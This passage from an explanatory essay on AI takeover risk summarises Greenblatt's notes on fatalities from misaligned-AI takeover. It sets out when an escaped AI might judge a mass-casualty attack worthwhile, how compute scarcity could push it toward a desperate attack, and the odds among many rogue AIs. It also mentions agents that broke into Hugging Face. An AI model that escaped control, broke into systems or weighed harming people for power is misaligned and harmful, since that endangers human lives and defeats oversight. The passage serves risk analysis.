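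This reason applies only to an AI with long-term aims and good judgement. It doesn't apply if the AI has a goal it can achieve quickly, if a person has told it to cause harm, or if harm is itself the aim. It also doesn't apply if the AI makes a mistake, as the agents did when they broke into Hugging Face for no benefit. An AI could misjudge how far an attack would spread. It might also consider a limited attack safe if it expected that the industry it needed would survive.

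In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to take or keep power without doing so. Failed attempts could also kill many people. However, an AI might spare people to keep human allies while it still needed them.

An escaped AI also falls further behind as others improve. Suppose it estimates that it has a 5% chance of achieving its aims if it waits and a 1% chance if it attacks now. It should then wait. But if the chance from waiting halves every six months as the leading projects advance, and the chance from attacking stays at 1%, attacking becomes the better option after about 14 months. The shortage of compute that makes an AI unlikely to gain control could therefore push it towards a desperate attack. It might equally make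 the AI willing to accept a deal it could trust, if anyone offered one.

The number of rogue AIs also matters, because mass harm requires only one of them to have that goal. Greenblatt expects that with many different rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass deaths. If each of 50 rogue AIs independently had a 3% chance of a destructive goal, the share in the Rogue Replication scenario, there would be a 78% chance that at least one had such a goal. Copies of one model would probably share their goals, so the chance for 50 copies would be closer to 3% than to 78%.

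Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. More than half of his extinction estimate comes from AIs that already hold nearly all power and expand their industry without leaving room for people. He thinks even a slight wish to keep people alive might prevent that, because keeping them alive would use perhaps less than a billionth of such an AI's eventual resources. One commenter accepts the reasoning but gives only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even that much.

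An AI on a small cluster is very far from that kind of expansion, and it needs people alive. That need protects people until the AI has machines or loyal helpers that can replace everyone else, or until it no longer expects to survive.
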